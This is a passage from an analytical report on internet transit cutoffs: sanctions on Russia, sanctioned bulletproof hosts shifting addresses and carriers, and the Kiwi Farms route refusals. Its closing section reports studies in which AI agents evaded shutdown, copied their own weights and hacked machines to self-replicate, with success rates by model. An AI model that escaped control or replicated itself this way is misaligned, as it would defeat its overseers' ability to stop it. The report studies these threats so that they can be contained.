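The policy has critics. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* argues that hosts with their own addresses and AS numbers can rebrand and rearrange their networks unless RIPE NCC intervenes. A freeze prevents formal transfers, but only once RIPE NCC has acted. Ukrinform's *Weaponization of stolen IP addresses* accuses RIPE NCC of breaching EU sanctions by serving the occupation authorities in Ukraine, where Russian companies took over addresses from local providers. Ukrinform is Ukraine's state news agency, and Ukraine is a party to the dispute. RIPE NCC's board holds that war and political disputes should not affect the means to communicate.

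Taking the addresses back wouldn't stop the former holder from announcing them, according to *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions* (Groothuis, Woodcock and colleagues, 2022), a paper by internet engineers, officials and politicians. Altering the registries' cryptographic records would have more effect, because large and well-secured networks check routes against them. But networks might then stop using the records, which would weaken a defense against hijacked routes for everyone. The paper calls this an "unacceptable risk". This is the better argument for RIPE NCC's restraint, because it doesn't depend on the registry being neutral.

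### The case against disconnecting a country

On 10 March 2022, two days after Lumen's announcement, more than 50 rights groups wrote to President Biden. Their letter, published by Access Now (2022), warned that interfering with Russians' internet access would hurt people who were organizing against the war, reporting on events in Russia or looking for news from abroad, and could make repression easier. The groups asked the government to authorize services for personal communication immediately and to consult civil society and technology companies before imposing sanctions, according to CADE's *Civil society urges USA and partners not to disrupt internet access*. The campaign's press release, published by Scoop as *U.S. Treasury Moves To Keep Russians Connected Despite Sanctions*, credits the letter with prompting the American license. The campaigners had an interest in claiming credit, but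 the license did grant much of what they wanted.

The Internet Society's objection is more about the network itself. Campbell and Gahnberg (2022) argue in *Internet Impact Brief* that global routing works because networks accept and pass on one another's routes for technical and economic reasons. If carriers begin refusing routes for political reasons, customers everywhere can be less confident that other networks will pass on their routes, and censoring governments gain a precedent. They also note that a targeted network stays connected to the internet unless all transit providers filter it. An incomplete boycott would therefore raise costs and reduce capacity for the public without isolating the state.

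Some evidence suggests that the equipment sanctions did that sort of harm. Kolomychenko found that they had raised telecom prices in Russia and led operators to cut plans for networks in remote regions, but had little effect on the war.

The argument about access to news has since weakened, because the Russian government has itself blocked much of the foreign internet, even with foreign carriers still serving the country. But people who evade the blocks need a working link to a server abroad, and a cutoff would remove it. In *Russia's new digital authoritarianism* (2026), the Finnish Institute of International Affairs still favored an open internet and recommended that sanctions and export controls target the foreign supply chains, largely arranged through China, that Russia's digital infrastructure depends on.

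### Narrower sanctions and who would join them

Groothuis and colleagues also reject cutting off a population, but they think networks could reasonably block military and propaganda agencies. They proposed using an open process to draw up a public list of addresses and domain names, which any network could choose to block automatically. Networks already use such lists against spam and malicious software. Woodcock (2022), in *The role of Internet governance in sanctions*, expected the list to be empty 99% of the time.

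The signatories, who agreed that disconnecting a country was disproportionate, included Doug Madory, Dmitry Kohmanyuk and the chief executive of DE-CIX, the Frankfurt internet exchange. Anyone organizing a boycott of a rogue network would want their support.

Few networks seem to have adopted even the narrow version. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (Kristoff, Resing and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence that this list or a rival proposal was widely used. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* describes one practical obstacle. Governments name the people and companies they sanction, but routers filter traffic by address, so somebody has to work out which addresses belong to whom and take the blame for mistakes.

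Providers also acted unevenly when the law required them to block sites. Kristoff and colleagues tested access to Russian media outlets that the EU had banned by name, and found that blocking varied widely between countries and between providers in the same country. Of the networks they saw blocking the broadcaster RT's main website, 77% had started within three months. Most blocking affected only domain name lookups, and users can often evade it by switching to another lookup service. These were mainly consumer providers blocking websites, so the results don't apply directly to carriers filtering routes. Still, a voluntary coalition of carriers would have no legal duty or regulator to make its members act together.

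The objections are much weaker when the target is a hosting company that serves criminals. No population depends on it for news. Woodcock also told Infosecurity Magazine that blocking sanctioned targets is "exactly the same problem set" as blocking spammers, with a different definition of bad behavior. The objections become somewhat stronger if the host also has many ordinary customers, or if it connects through a national operator such as Rostelecom. To keep the coalition together, its organizers would need to list the host's own addresses, publish their evidence and avoid blocking the operator's other customers.

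## Case reports on sanctioned hosting companies and their upstreams

Abuse-tolerant hosts, also called bulletproof hosts, ignore or resist complaints about their customers, even when those customers are criminals. They have more reason than most businesses to fear a transit cutoff, but in the best-documented recent cases they seem to have relied mostly on methods other than collecting upstreams. After governments sanctioned Aeza Group and Stark Industries in 2025, both moved addresses to new companies and new AS numbers, and both still had carriers willing to serve them. Several smaller hosts reached the internet almost entirely through one German carrier, aurologic.

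The American host McColo went offline in November 2008 when its upstreams dropped it. Troyak lost its upstreams in March 2010 but was back online within days through new ones.

Most of the evidence on the recent cases comes from companies that sell security products, such as lists of dangerous internet addresses. Reports of hosts that stay online despite sanctions promote those products better than reports of hosts that shut down. Hosts that shut down also leave researchers little to write about, so the published cases are a poor guide to how often hosts survive.

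### Names, numbers and routes

A hosting company has a company name, an AS number and blocks of IP addresses, and it can change each of them separately. Suppose a sanctioned host transfers its addresses to a new firm, which announces them under a new AS number. A bank that checks the new firm against a sanctions list will find nothing, and a filter on the old AS number will no longer match. A filter on the addresses will keep working until the firm leases different ones.

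The new firm still needs a carrier. If Alder and Birch recognize it and refuse to serve it, it is as isolated as Host would have been. Renumbering helps only against people and routers that identify a host by its old name or number. It doesn't replace a lost carrier, as a second upstream can.

### Aeza Group

Aeza is a Russian host, founded in 2021, that operates mainly through a British company, Aeza International. It lost an upstream almost a year before any government sanctioned it. In July 2024 the digital rights organization Qurium published a report on Doppelgänger, a Russian disinformation campaign whose infrastructure included Aeza. The following month, according to the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, Aeza disclosed that the British provider DataCamp had ended its contract and that Aeza was now working with aurologic. The switch matches the earlier replacement model,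 though nobody seems to have recorded how long it took.

The US Treasury sanctioned Aeza on 1 July 2025, the date given by the security companies Recorded Future and Silent Push. The investigative outlet VSquare gives November, probably because a second round of sanctions that month covered some of Aeza's new shell companies. The two security companies traced what Aeza did between the two rounds.

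| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July | The United States sanctions Aeza. A record for a Serbian company, Smart Digital Ideas, appears in the RIPE database at 20:40 UTC, and within a day Aeza starts moving its American addresses there |
| 3–4 July | A British company, Hypercore, appears and receives an address block from Smart Digital Ideas |
| 7 July | Smart Digital Ideas receives its own AS number, with Aeza International as its sponsor at the registry |
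| 10 July | The registry allocates AS211522, which Hypercore operates |
| 20 July | Silent Push detects address blocks moving from Aeza's AS210644 to Hypercore's number |
| 19 September | Britain sanctions Aeza International |

Silent Push suggests that Aeza was either rebranding or handing over to a close associate. But Aeza moved only part of its network. Hypercore's network number had just over 2,100 addresses on 20 July. In November Aeza's original number was still in use, and aurologic carried about half of its address blocks. *Bulletproof Hosting Watch* (kevlar-agent, 2026), a weekly bulletin that an AI agent compiles from internet scans, still listed 71,701 visible machines under that number in September 2026.

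Aeza's main network kept its original AS number, so the company didn't need its new ones to stay connected. The new numbers protected resources that Aeza might otherwise have lost to American sanctions. Aeza also had more than one upstream, since aurologic carried only half of its address blocks. It is unclear whether the other upstreams had the capacity to take over aurologic's half.

The British sanctions ban business with Aeza and also require internet access services to take reasonable steps to stop users in the United Kingdom from reaching Aeza's sites. Even if every British provider complied, Aeza would lose only its British audience.

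### The hosts behind aurologic

aurologic took over the network of an older German company in 2023 and sells transit and data center space from Langen, near Frankfurt. In November 2025 Recorded Future reported that more than a dozen hosts it suspected of enabling cybercrime used aurologic as an upstream. For five of them, it gave the share of address blocks that aurologic carried.

| Host | IPv4 address blocks carried by aurologic | Observed in 2025 |
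|---|---|---|
| Aeza International | about half | November |
| Railnet | 18 of 19 | August |
| Global-Data System IT | 11 of 11 | September |
| Femo IT Solutions | 2 of 2 | by November |
| AS209800, in the name of metaspinner | 12 of 12 | October |

The four hosts other than Aeza announced 44 blocks, and aurologic carried 43 of them. The remaining block, which belonged to Railnet, went through Pfcloud, another German provider. But Pfcloud is on Recorded Future's list of networks linked to aurologic, so that path may not have been independent of aurologic. If aurologic had ended its service to these four companies, they would have lost nearly all their working routes at once.

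They might have had idle backup connections that routing data doesn't reveal, and they could have looked for another carrier, as Aeza did in 2024. Finding one would have been harder with all of them looking at once, because they would have been competing for the few carriers willing to accept them, just after losing the one that had accepted the most of them.

The history of AS209800 shows that renumbering does little to reduce this dependence. Somebody registered the number in April 2025 in the name of metaspinner, a Hamburg software company, which later gave Recorded Future evidence that the registration was fraudulent. On 16 October all twelve blocks moved to Railnet's AS number, with a new registered user called Lanedo. Lanedo is also the name of a real Hamburg company, which Recorded Future believes the same people were impersonating. But Railnet also relied almost entirely on aurologic.

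Some hosts reach aurologic through other hosts. Qurium's *Disinformation, Malware and Drugs* lists AS215826 as belonging to Aeza Group. By November 2025, Recorded Future listed the same number under Partner Hosting, a British company that connected through WAIcore, an aurologic customer. A carrier that checks only the companies it bills would miss an indirect customer like Partner Hosting.

### aurologic's defense

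aurologic's chief executive, Joseph Hofmann, has defended the company several times. Hofmann told the German investigative newsroom CORRECTIV in June 2024 that dropping every suspect customer would eventually leave the company without sales, and that he would act when the authorities contacted him formally. On the day of the American sanctions, Hofmann wrote on an industry forum that the customer in question was not Aeza Group LLC. That was accurate, since aurologic was not an upstream of that company's network. It was a major upstream of Aeza International, though, and the Treasury had sanctioned both.

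The legal argument is better. According to Recorded Future, German and EU law does not generally require a transit provider to monitor its customers, and a provider becomes responsible only once it has actual knowledge of illegal use. A published report that a network is full of malware may not count as knowledge of a particular offense. aurologic says it checks complaints, forwards them to the customer and may block the address if the problem persists for 24 hours. American and British sanctions don't automatically bind a German company doing business in Germany, and VSquare noted that Europe had taken no action against Aeza.

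The law probably allowed aurologic to keep Aeza as a customer but didn't require it to, and DataCamp had already dropped Aeza without waiting for sanctions. Recorded Future could not establish why so many suspect hosts had gathered at aurologic, but suggests that aurologic's public statements of neutrality reassured them.

Neither the authorities nor aurologic's own upstreams seem to have taken public action against it since. In *DROP These Hosting Networks Before They Get the Drop on You* (August 2026), Piscitello used an AI model to help compare several months of spam, malware and phishing data. Networks from the aurologic group, including Femo IT Solutions, hosted more of this abuse than two notorious Russian hosts, Prospero and Proton66. aurologic also connected Neon Core Network, an American host with an alarming number of abuse reports, although Piscitello could not confirm that it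 is abuse-tolerant.

Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists that network operators use to reject traffic, pressures carriers to stop serving hosts that tolerate abuse. Jonas Arnold (2026), in *Bulletproof Hosting*, explains that these hosts can replace most of what they need, but that address brokers and carriers are essential and limited in number. If a carrier repeatedly serves such hosts or ignores reports about them, Spamhaus lists the carrier's own networks, and operators using the blocklists then reject traffic from the carrier's legitimate customers too. Arnold writes that even the most stubborn suppliers eventually give in.

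This is hard to test because "eventually" sets no deadline, and Spamhaus has an interest in saying that its lists work. In April 2025 it publicly criticized aurologic for a long history with such hosts, which Hofmann denied. Aurologic was still connecting suspect networks sixteen months later. This doesn't necessarily mean the method failed, because criticism is milder than a listing, and it is unclear from the available accounts whether Spamhaus listed aurologic's own networks.

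### Stark Industries before and after the sanctions

Stark Industries Solutions was registered in Britain two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Two Moldovan brothers, Ivan and Iurie Neculiti, ran it with their older company, PQ.Hosting. The EU accused it of providing infrastructure for Russian cyberattacks and disinformation. Recorded Future followed its reorganization through registry records.

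| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10–13 April | Stark's Russian address blocks start moving to UFO Hosting, a Moscow company founded in February |
| 8 May | Radio Free Europe's Moldovan service reports from a leaked document that the EU plans to sanction the brothers |
| 13–16 May | A new Moldovan company, PQ Hosting Plus, appears in the registry and takes over Stark's AS44477 |
| 20 May | The EU sanctions Stark and the brothers |
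| 28–29 May | WorkTitans, a Dutch company, appears in the registry and starts receiving address blocks. PQ.Hosting renames itself THE.Hosting |
| 23–24 June | WorkTitans becomes a registry member and receives AS209847 |

The press leak can explain the moves in May but not those in April. Recorded Future believes Stark may have anticipated the sanctions by then. Alternatively, the April transfers may have had nothing to do with the EU, since Russia's rules for foreign hosting companies already gave Stark a reason to put its Russian business into a local firm.

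The registry's policy is to freeze the resources of sanctioned holders, so moving AS44477 before the sanctions mattered. By 20 May its holder was PQ Hosting Plus. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the EU had sanctioned PQ Hosting, but Recorded Future's copy of the EU's entries lists only Stark and the two brothers. The Moldovan company could therefore pass address blocks to WorkTitans without being on the list.

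### When the traffic moved

GreyNoise runs sensors around the internet that record unsolicited traffic, such as scans for weak passwords. Traffic from the old number, AS44477, peaked between 18 August and 15 September, dropped sharply in the week of 20 October and had almost stopped by 10 November. Traffic from the new number, AS209847, began rising on 25 August.

GreyNoise classified the two networks' activity in nearly identical ways. Of the commercial VPN services it found, 24 appeared on both networks, 11 only on the old network and 9 only on the new one. The machines' technical fingerprints also overlapped. This is good evidence that much of the business had moved, though not necessarily all its customers. A server operator who commented on KrebsOnSecurity's article reported seeing malicious traffic from Stark fall and reappear at unrelated hosts.

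Such traffic is a poor measure of connectivity, however, because a network can send much less of it without losing any upstreams. The September 2026 bulletin reported that sessions from Aeza's network to the sensors had fallen from 80,345 to 97 in one week, yet it also found more than 71,000 visible machines there. Part of the drop may have come from a change to the sensors.

AS44477 was still sending heavy traffic in September 2025, four months after the sanctions, so carriers must still have been accepting its routes. Loss of transit therefore didn't force Stark's successors to change AS numbers, and they had time to move customers gradually. The case can't show how a host would cope if all its carriers dropped it at once.

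### How many upstreams the successor had

The holder of AS209847 writes the network's registry entry, which describes intended arrangements that may never have existed. The entry lists ten neighboring networks from which AS209847 would accept routes to the whole internet, which normally indicates that they provide it with transit. They include Cogent, Arelion, RETN, Hurricane Electric and the Dutch company MIRhosting. If all ten had been upstreams, AS209847 would have been far better connected than most legitimate hosts.

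KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that WorkTitans got its connectivity only through MIRhosting, which had also been one of Stark's two main connections before the sanctions. On 18 May 2026, Dutch investigators seized more than 800 servers and arrested the two men behind WorkTitans and MIRhosting. Within a week, MIRhosting announced that it had paused its services to WorkTitans.

*Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning*, an account of the raid by the security company ELLIO, reports that AS209847 was still announcing 484 IPv4 address blocks on 26 May. The network should have disappeared if MIRhosting had been its only upstream and the pause had included transit. WorkTitans must have had another upstream, found one within days, or kept its transit from MIRhosting despite the announcement. If it already had another upstream, this would be the clearest case here of multihoming saving a host, but confirming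 this would require a list of the upstreams in use before and after the pause.

After the raid, about a third of the address ranges that ELLIO had seen the network use in the previous 90 days were gone from global routing, and none had reappeared under another AS number. Customers received a message that the data on the seized servers was lost. Yet the number of machines attacking ELLIO's sensors from AS209847 each day rose from about 20 on the day of the raid to 32 two days later. The network probably had servers that the Dutch investigators had not reached, since registry data placed many of its address blocks in Latvia, Portugal and Bosnia.

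kevlar-agent recorded 9,085 sessions from AS209847 in the last week of October 2026, almost all from one machine on one day. Unless the sender forged its address, at least part of the network was still connected five months after the raid.

### Two European suppliers, two outcomes

aurologic and MIRhosting both sold connectivity in the EU to hosts under sanctions, but only MIRhosting's owner is known to have been arrested. The likely reason is which government had sanctioned the customer. Aeza was on American and British lists, which left a German carrier free to decide for itself. Stark was on the EU's list, and supplying it or its owners with economic resources, even indirectly, is an offense in the Netherlands. Dutch investigators suspect that this is what happened, according to The Record, which reports that the second suspect's company allegedly provided the internet connectivity.

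MIRhosting's owner, Andrey Nesterenko, denies evading sanctions and told KrebsOnSecurity that the hardware and customers had gone to WorkTitans before the sanctions. The registry transfers to WorkTitans began nine days after the sanctions, but the parties could have agreed on a sale or moved equipment earlier without telling the registry.

A foreign supplier protects a host only if it is outside the jurisdiction of the government trying to cut the host off. A Dutch successor was a strange choice for a host under EU sanctions, if the aim was to evade them, because it put the new company, its owner and many of its servers within reach of the authorities that had to enforce the sanctions. UFO Hosting in Moscow was out of their reach, and ELLIO found it still connected after the raid, though with little activity.

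### Arrests, seizures and new hosts

Some hosts barely depend on their own upstreams because they rent from other hosting companies. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) describes a service run by Alexander Volosovik, a Russian known online as yalishanda. It used fast flux, which puts intermediary machines in front of a customer's website and changes which ones the domain name points to from hour to hour. The service had 179 addresses at 19 hosting companies, so disconnecting one of those companies from all its upstreams would have removed only some of the intermediaries.

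The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Volosovik's company, Media Land, in November 2025. The service broke down in late April 2026, around the time Volosovik was facing house arrest in Moscow in a Russian fraud case. Of the 2,240 customer domains Intel 471 had been tracking, 1,439 were still active in June, and 1,156 of those still used known parts of the service.

Intel 471 concludes that about 80% of the infrastructure and customer domains remained operational. But the 1,156 domains behind that figure are 80% of those still active, and only 52% of the original 2,240. Many of the original domains were probably phishing sites, which seldom last long, so some of the decline would have happened without the arrest. At least 84 domains moved to Cloudflare, a large mainstream company, which suggests that some customers preferred to risk detection there rather than use another underground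 host.

Former resellers and newcomers have taken over much of the demand, and Intel 471 expects the market to remain fragmented. Fragmentation makes it harder to know whom to cut off, but the hosts aren't necessarily more independent. A small new host may rent from the same address brokers and depend on the same carriers as the one it replaced. Intel 471 thinks the newcomers may also be less resilient at first.

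Virtualine, which rented at least 14 address blocks announced by Railnet, offered company transfers as a service. According to the US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026), Virtualine offered in March 2026 to move a customer to an unaffiliated shell company after an official police request, then switch the server back on. The customer would have a new host on paper, but if the shell company also connected through Railnet, the traffic would still depend on aurologic.

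The FBI seized Virtualine's sales website on 27 October. Martin (2026), in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*, reports that Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the carrier Lumen assisted the investigation. The Justice Department wrote that Virtualine was still hosting a site involved in the case, so the seizure had not taken its servers offline. Neither account mentions a transit cutoff.

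A day later, *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that Dutch police had seized dozens of servers while investigating an unnamed abuse-tolerant host and had obtained information on more than 3,000 of its customers. A transit cutoff would have made the servers unreachable for a while, but it would have left the machines and the customer information with the host.

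## When carriers refuse the routes of a customer's customer: the Kiwi Farms case

Kiwi Farms is an internet forum whose users organize harassment campaigns, often against transgender people. The Washington Post reported in September 2023 that at least three of their targets had died by suicide. After earlier attempts to take the forum offline, its owner, Joshua Moon, set up his own internet provider, 1776 Solutions, with its own hardware, AS number and addresses. This let him change carriers without changing addresses and buy service from several at once. In 2022 and 2023, large carriers that had no contract with Moon refused his routes, so the case tests whether route refusal can defeat multihoming.

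### From Cloudflare to Hurricane Electric

The campaign to take down the forum began on 22 August 2022, after a forum member's false report sent armed police to the home of Clara Sorrenti, a Canadian activist. In *No Easy Way Out*, Vu, Hutchings and Anderson reconstruct the later events from company statements and Moon's announcements. Their paper is unrelated to the routing study of the same title described earlier. The last row of the table comes from *Free Speech Hurricane*, an article on LowEndBox, a blog about cheap hosting.

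| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27–28 August 2022 | An internet provider discards the forum's traffic, and the forum is silent for two days |
| 3 September | Cloudflare, an American company, stops protecting the forum from attacks |
| 5 September | DDoS-Guard, its Russian replacement, withdraws |
| 15 September | DiamWall, the next replacement, withdraws |
| 19–26 September | The forum is completely down |
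| 23–29 October | The forum is completely down again after the carrier Zayo blocks it |
| 22 December | A provider discards the forum's traffic, and activity briefly drops by 70% |
| 27 July 2023 | Moon's supplier finds that the carrier Hurricane Electric is refusing one of his address blocks |

Cloudflare, DDoS-Guard and DiamWall filtered traffic between the forum and its visitors, blocking floods of junk traffic meant to knock it offline. They were not acting as its carriers. When they left, Moon's routes could stay in place, but attackers could overwhelm his servers, so the September outage is weak evidence about transit.

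Zayo, by contrast, was one of Moon's upstreams. LowEndBox's *Do You Want to Host Kiwi Farms?* (2022) reported that Zayo dropped the forum 12 hours after Moon signed up, leaving him with a single upstream. Zayo told The Washington Post that the forum had violated its acceptable use policy, the rules its customers agree to follow. This was an ordinary transit cutoff, and it began the longest outage that was clearly caused mainly by a carrier.

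### How far activity fell

Vu and colleagues had been copying the forum's public posts for years. Their collection contains 10.1 million posts by about 59,000 users, from January 2013 to the end of 2022. This let them count daily posts, threads and active users before and after Cloudflare dropped the forum. They used estimates from the analytics company Similarweb to measure web traffic to six of the forum's domains from July to December 2022. When they checked Similarweb's method against 19 million traffic records of their own, they found that it undercounted visits but followed the trend well, with a correlation of 0.83.

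Activity on the forum fell by about 20% right after Cloudflare withdrew, while publicity briefly raised visits by around half. By 18 September activity had fallen to zero. The forum returned on 27 September, went silent again on 23 October and came back on 30 October. It was completely down for about 15 of the 120 days between Cloudflare's withdrawal and the end of the year.

Posts, threads, active users and traffic all settled at about half their earlier level. The drop was much larger than the usual daily variation. A random day after 3 September had fewer posts than a random day from the two months before about 95% of the time. A rival forum, Lolcow Farm, showed no significant change, so a general decline in such forums doesn't explain the drop.

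Casual users accounted for most of the loss. About 87% of them left, compared with half of the core members, a group of 5,159 who had written 80% of the posts. Many had moved temporarily to Moon's channels on the messaging app Telegram, which sometimes had more messages than the forum.

These figures measure how many people came back, not how many could connect. A security breach in September had also forced users to reset their passwords, which may have led some to give up. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer whom the forum had targeted and who helped lead the campaign, suggests in *Reverse engineering hate* (2023) that some apparent newcomers may have been old members who had lost their passwords. Vu and colleagues had looked for such people by comparing usernames and found few, though their method would miss anyone who chose an entirely new name. Fong-Jones also thought that four months was too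 short to judge an effort that took years.

### What the tier-1 carriers did

According to Vu and colleagues, from 23 October 2022 the tier-1 carriers Lumen, Arelion, GTT and Zayo and the smaller provider Voxility intermittently refused the forum's routes or "blackholed" them. A carrier that blackholes an address accepts packets for it and discards them. Blackholing can do more damage than refusing the route, because a multihomed customer's router may not switch to its other provider while the first still announces a route.

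Moon describes a more severe cutoff in *Kiwi Farms ISP and Service Provider Tier List*, a forum post from about 2024. He claims that campaigners got the upstream carriers of one of his hosts to block his routes one by one, until only people in Finland could connect directly. No independent measurement confirms this.

Moon claims that Arelion was the last remaining carrier and that it never interfered. But *Cutting a Hydra's Head* (Yen, 2025) describes a December 2022 message in which he listed Arelion among the carriers blocking him. Vu and colleagues used Moon's announcements in their reconstruction, so their mention of Arelion may not be independent evidence.

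Moon claims that customers of CenturyLink, Lumen's consumer provider, could not open the forum even after he had stopped using Lumen as an upstream, and that the blocks also affected other American providers that relied on Lumen. He says Lumen lifted the blocks after customers complained to it and the FCC, but still would not carry his routes.

Yen confirms that Moon had asked forum users to complain to their own providers. On 14 January 2023 Moon announced that no tier-1 carrier was still blackholing the forum. If he was right, the carriers' blocking had lasted less than three months. Filtering routes limits what a carrier's own customers can reach, so the carrier has to answer their complaints for as long as the filter is in place, whereas ending a contract only loses it one customer.

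Refusal by several large carriers can still hurt a small network more than losing one upstream, because a contract with another carrier cannot restore access for people whose only provider filters the network's routes. Moon's forum nevertheless came back on 30 October by routing through other providers, while some of the refusals continued. The four tier-1 carriers that Vu and colleagues name made the forum unreliable for part of its audience, but it went offline for a week in October only because Moon also lost Zayo when he had too little other transit.

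### One address block, three contracts away

Hurricane Electric's refusal in July 2023 is the best-documented example of a carrier acting at a distance. The American host IncogNET was announcing a block of IPv6 addresses for Moon. It bought its connectivity from another host, Crunchbits, which was a customer of Hurricane. The announcement traveled along this path:

**Moon's addresses → IncogNET → Crunchbits → Hurricane Electric → Hurricane's customers and peers**

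There is a contract at each of the first three arrows, but none between Moon and Hurricane.

Hurricane refused the one block and went on carrying everything else for Crunchbits. If it had ended its contract with Crunchbits, every other Crunchbits customer would have lost that connection too. IncogNET's operator told LowEndBox that nobody had received a complaint or a warning. Hurricane later also refused the larger block that Moon's addresses came from.

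Crunchbits had a second upstream, but that carrier updated its filters by hand and had not yet added Moon's block. For those few days the block was in practice single-homed, so losing Hurricane cut it off from the wider internet. If the second upstream had been working, only networks that depended entirely on Hurricane could have lost access, like North's single-homed customers in the earlier example. The episode shows that a carrier can precisely block a customer's customer's customer, but it doesn't show that one carrier can defeat multihoming, because the backup was not yet working.

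According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the forum was still available about a month later at one ordinary web address and through Tor, a network that hides where a site is hosted. Moon claims that Hurricane kept refusing direct announcements of his own IP addresses but never blocked the forum when it used a supplier's addresses.

### Suppliers abroad

DDoS-Guard's Russian base did little to protect Kiwi Farms, though Russia's very bad relations with the West might have made the company seem a safe choice for a forum under pressure from North American activists. The forum switched to DDoS-Guard on 4 September 2022, as TechRadar's *Kiwi Farms dropped by second web hosting provider* (2022) reports, and lost its service the next day. DDoS-Guard said that it normally restricted a site only in cases such as a court order, but had acted this time after "multiple"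 complaints, according to The Star's *Second web hosting provider drops harassment site Kiwi Farms* (2022). Moon claims that the company feared American law enforcement.

Without a court order, the Dutch data center company Worldstream also told IncogNET to remove the forum from its network in the Netherlands, citing possible future legislation and bad publicity. IncogNET's operator told LowEndBox that Worldstream had been polite and had not set a harsh deadline, which he contrasted with Hurricane's silence.

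The forum returned despite this pressure. In late October 2022, Moon wrote that he had rebuilt the system with servers in several countries, and he later built his own protection against attacks. He also claims that a Polish host ignored Cogent's demands to remove the forum. Complaints can reach suppliers in any country, but each supplier decides whether to act on them, and the forum needed only a few that would not.

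According to Fong-Jones, campaigners against the forum complained first to the company closest to it, waited a week, then complained to that company's supplier, citing the clauses of its policy that the forum had broken. Larger companies took several weeks to respond. By November 2023, 12 volunteers had spent 16 months and thousands of hours on this, and 42 providers had dropped the forum. That averages one provider every 12 days or so, while Moon had recovered from both of his 2022 outages in about a week.

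The campaign also spent about £100,000 on litigation. In October 2023 an Australian court ordered Flow Chemical, a Brisbane company that Fong-Jones had accused of helping to keep the forum online, to pay her A$445,000 plus costs. The company had not defended the case. A judgment like this can deter suppliers when complaints alone don't, provided the court has power over them or their assets.

In September 2023 Fong-Jones told The Washington Post that the campaign would win because the number of possible suppliers was finite. More than two years later, Moon had not run out of them.

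### Should carriers judge content?

Hurricane Electric first told Crunchbits that it could not accept the block "at this time". The next day it cited a violation of its acceptable use policy but did not say what the violation was. According to EFF, the company's position is that the policy requires direct customers to police their own customers as well as themselves. A LowEndBox reader quoted clauses from the policy that ban using the network to harass people and advocating violence against a person or class of people.

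EFF called the forum's conduct indefensible but said Hurricane was wrong to interfere. It argued that tier-1 carriers know almost nothing about the speakers whose traffic they carry and have no staff able to judge content well. People a carrier blocks may also have nowhere else to go. Once a carrier has blocked one site, it will find it harder to refuse when, for example, a state official demands that it block information about abortion. EFF wanted the police and courts to pursue the people responsible for the harassment.

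Alejandra Caraballo of Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic replied that EFF had overlooked how threats and unequal power can themselves silence people. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, thought that governments should decide what to forbid, rather than network providers, although his company had dropped the forum.

EFF's point about having nowhere else to go doesn't fit this case well, since EFF itself found the forum still online. Its argument about precedent is stronger, and Hurricane made the problem worse by refusing to explain itself, because nobody outside the company could tell what would justify the next refusal. The policy argument gives Hurricane some contractual basis for filtering what Crunchbits sent, since Crunchbits had agreed to Hurricane's rules. But a peer that passes on the same route has not necessarily agreed to those rules, and a carrier must also refuse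 routes from peers to block a multihomed network completely.

IncogNET complained to the attorney general of Washington State, where a statute forbids providers of "broadband internet access service" from blocking lawful content. It is unclear whether the statute covers selling transit to another company. Moon claims that Hurricane contested the matter with the attorney general's office, but the accounts of the dispute do not include the outcome.

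Court orders would answer some of EFF's objections, but Vu and colleagues doubt the orders would work better. A government would have to observe the effect of each order and go back to court for the next one, so each step would take months instead of hours. They think taking down a forum like this requires arresting or otherwise stopping the person who maintains it, but Moon had been careful to denounce his users' crimes.

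### The forum and its network in 2026

Moon's own network has disappeared. In March 2026, IPinfo's *AS number details* listed his AS number as inactive, with no addresses, peers or upstreams. Another directory's entry, *AS397702*, showed no address blocks in May. Hurricane's refusal to carry his blocks would have been a good reason to give them up, but he could also have done so to save money or effort.

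Kiwi Farms outlasted the network. Yen reports that the forum stayed online during a global Cloudflare outage on 18 November 2025, when many large sites went down. In September 2026 an American court dismissed a suit that the forum's operating company and another forum, 4chan, had brought against Britain's online safety regulator. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) describes the company as still operating the forum, though the court case did not test the forum's network connections.

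The most likely explanation is that the forum now uses addresses that belong to its hosts, as Moon described doing by 2024. Someone who checked only his AS number would conclude that the carriers had cut the forum off. To block the forum now, the carriers would have to filter individual addresses, which Moon can change, or refuse whole blocks of addresses that also serve the hosts' other customers.

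## Rogue AI agents on foreign networks: what a transit cutoff could do

There seems to be no public record of carriers cutting off a network to stop a rogue AI agent. Estimates of what such a cutoff would achieve have to rely on experiments on AI agents and on what happened to Russia, the sanctioned hosts and Kiwi Farms. Those networks are an imperfect comparison because the people who ran them wanted to stay online, whereas a company that finds a rogue agent on one of its servers will usually want to remove it.

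The agent's developer may be unable to help. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, points out that an organization can control the agents on its own systems, but control in open environments depends on public infrastructure and collective action. Carriers are part of that infrastructure, and they can act without access to the machine an agent runs on.

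### What agents had done by late 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, concluded that AI systems had evaded attempts to shut them down only in certain laboratory settings. In one study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with them and suitable hardware can run it.) But models could not reliably complete other steps, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks, and they lost track of long tasks. The report's chart of replication tasks covers Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which newer models had overtaken by February.

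Three months later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole sequence at once. The researchers gave an agent on one machine a single prompt to break into a second machine, copy a language model and its supporting software there, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The researchers made the targets easy, with one weakness each and no defenses.

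| Model controlling the agent | Where it ran | Successful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Two H100 processors | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 processor | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Its developer's servers | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Its developer's servers | 2 of 36 | 6% |
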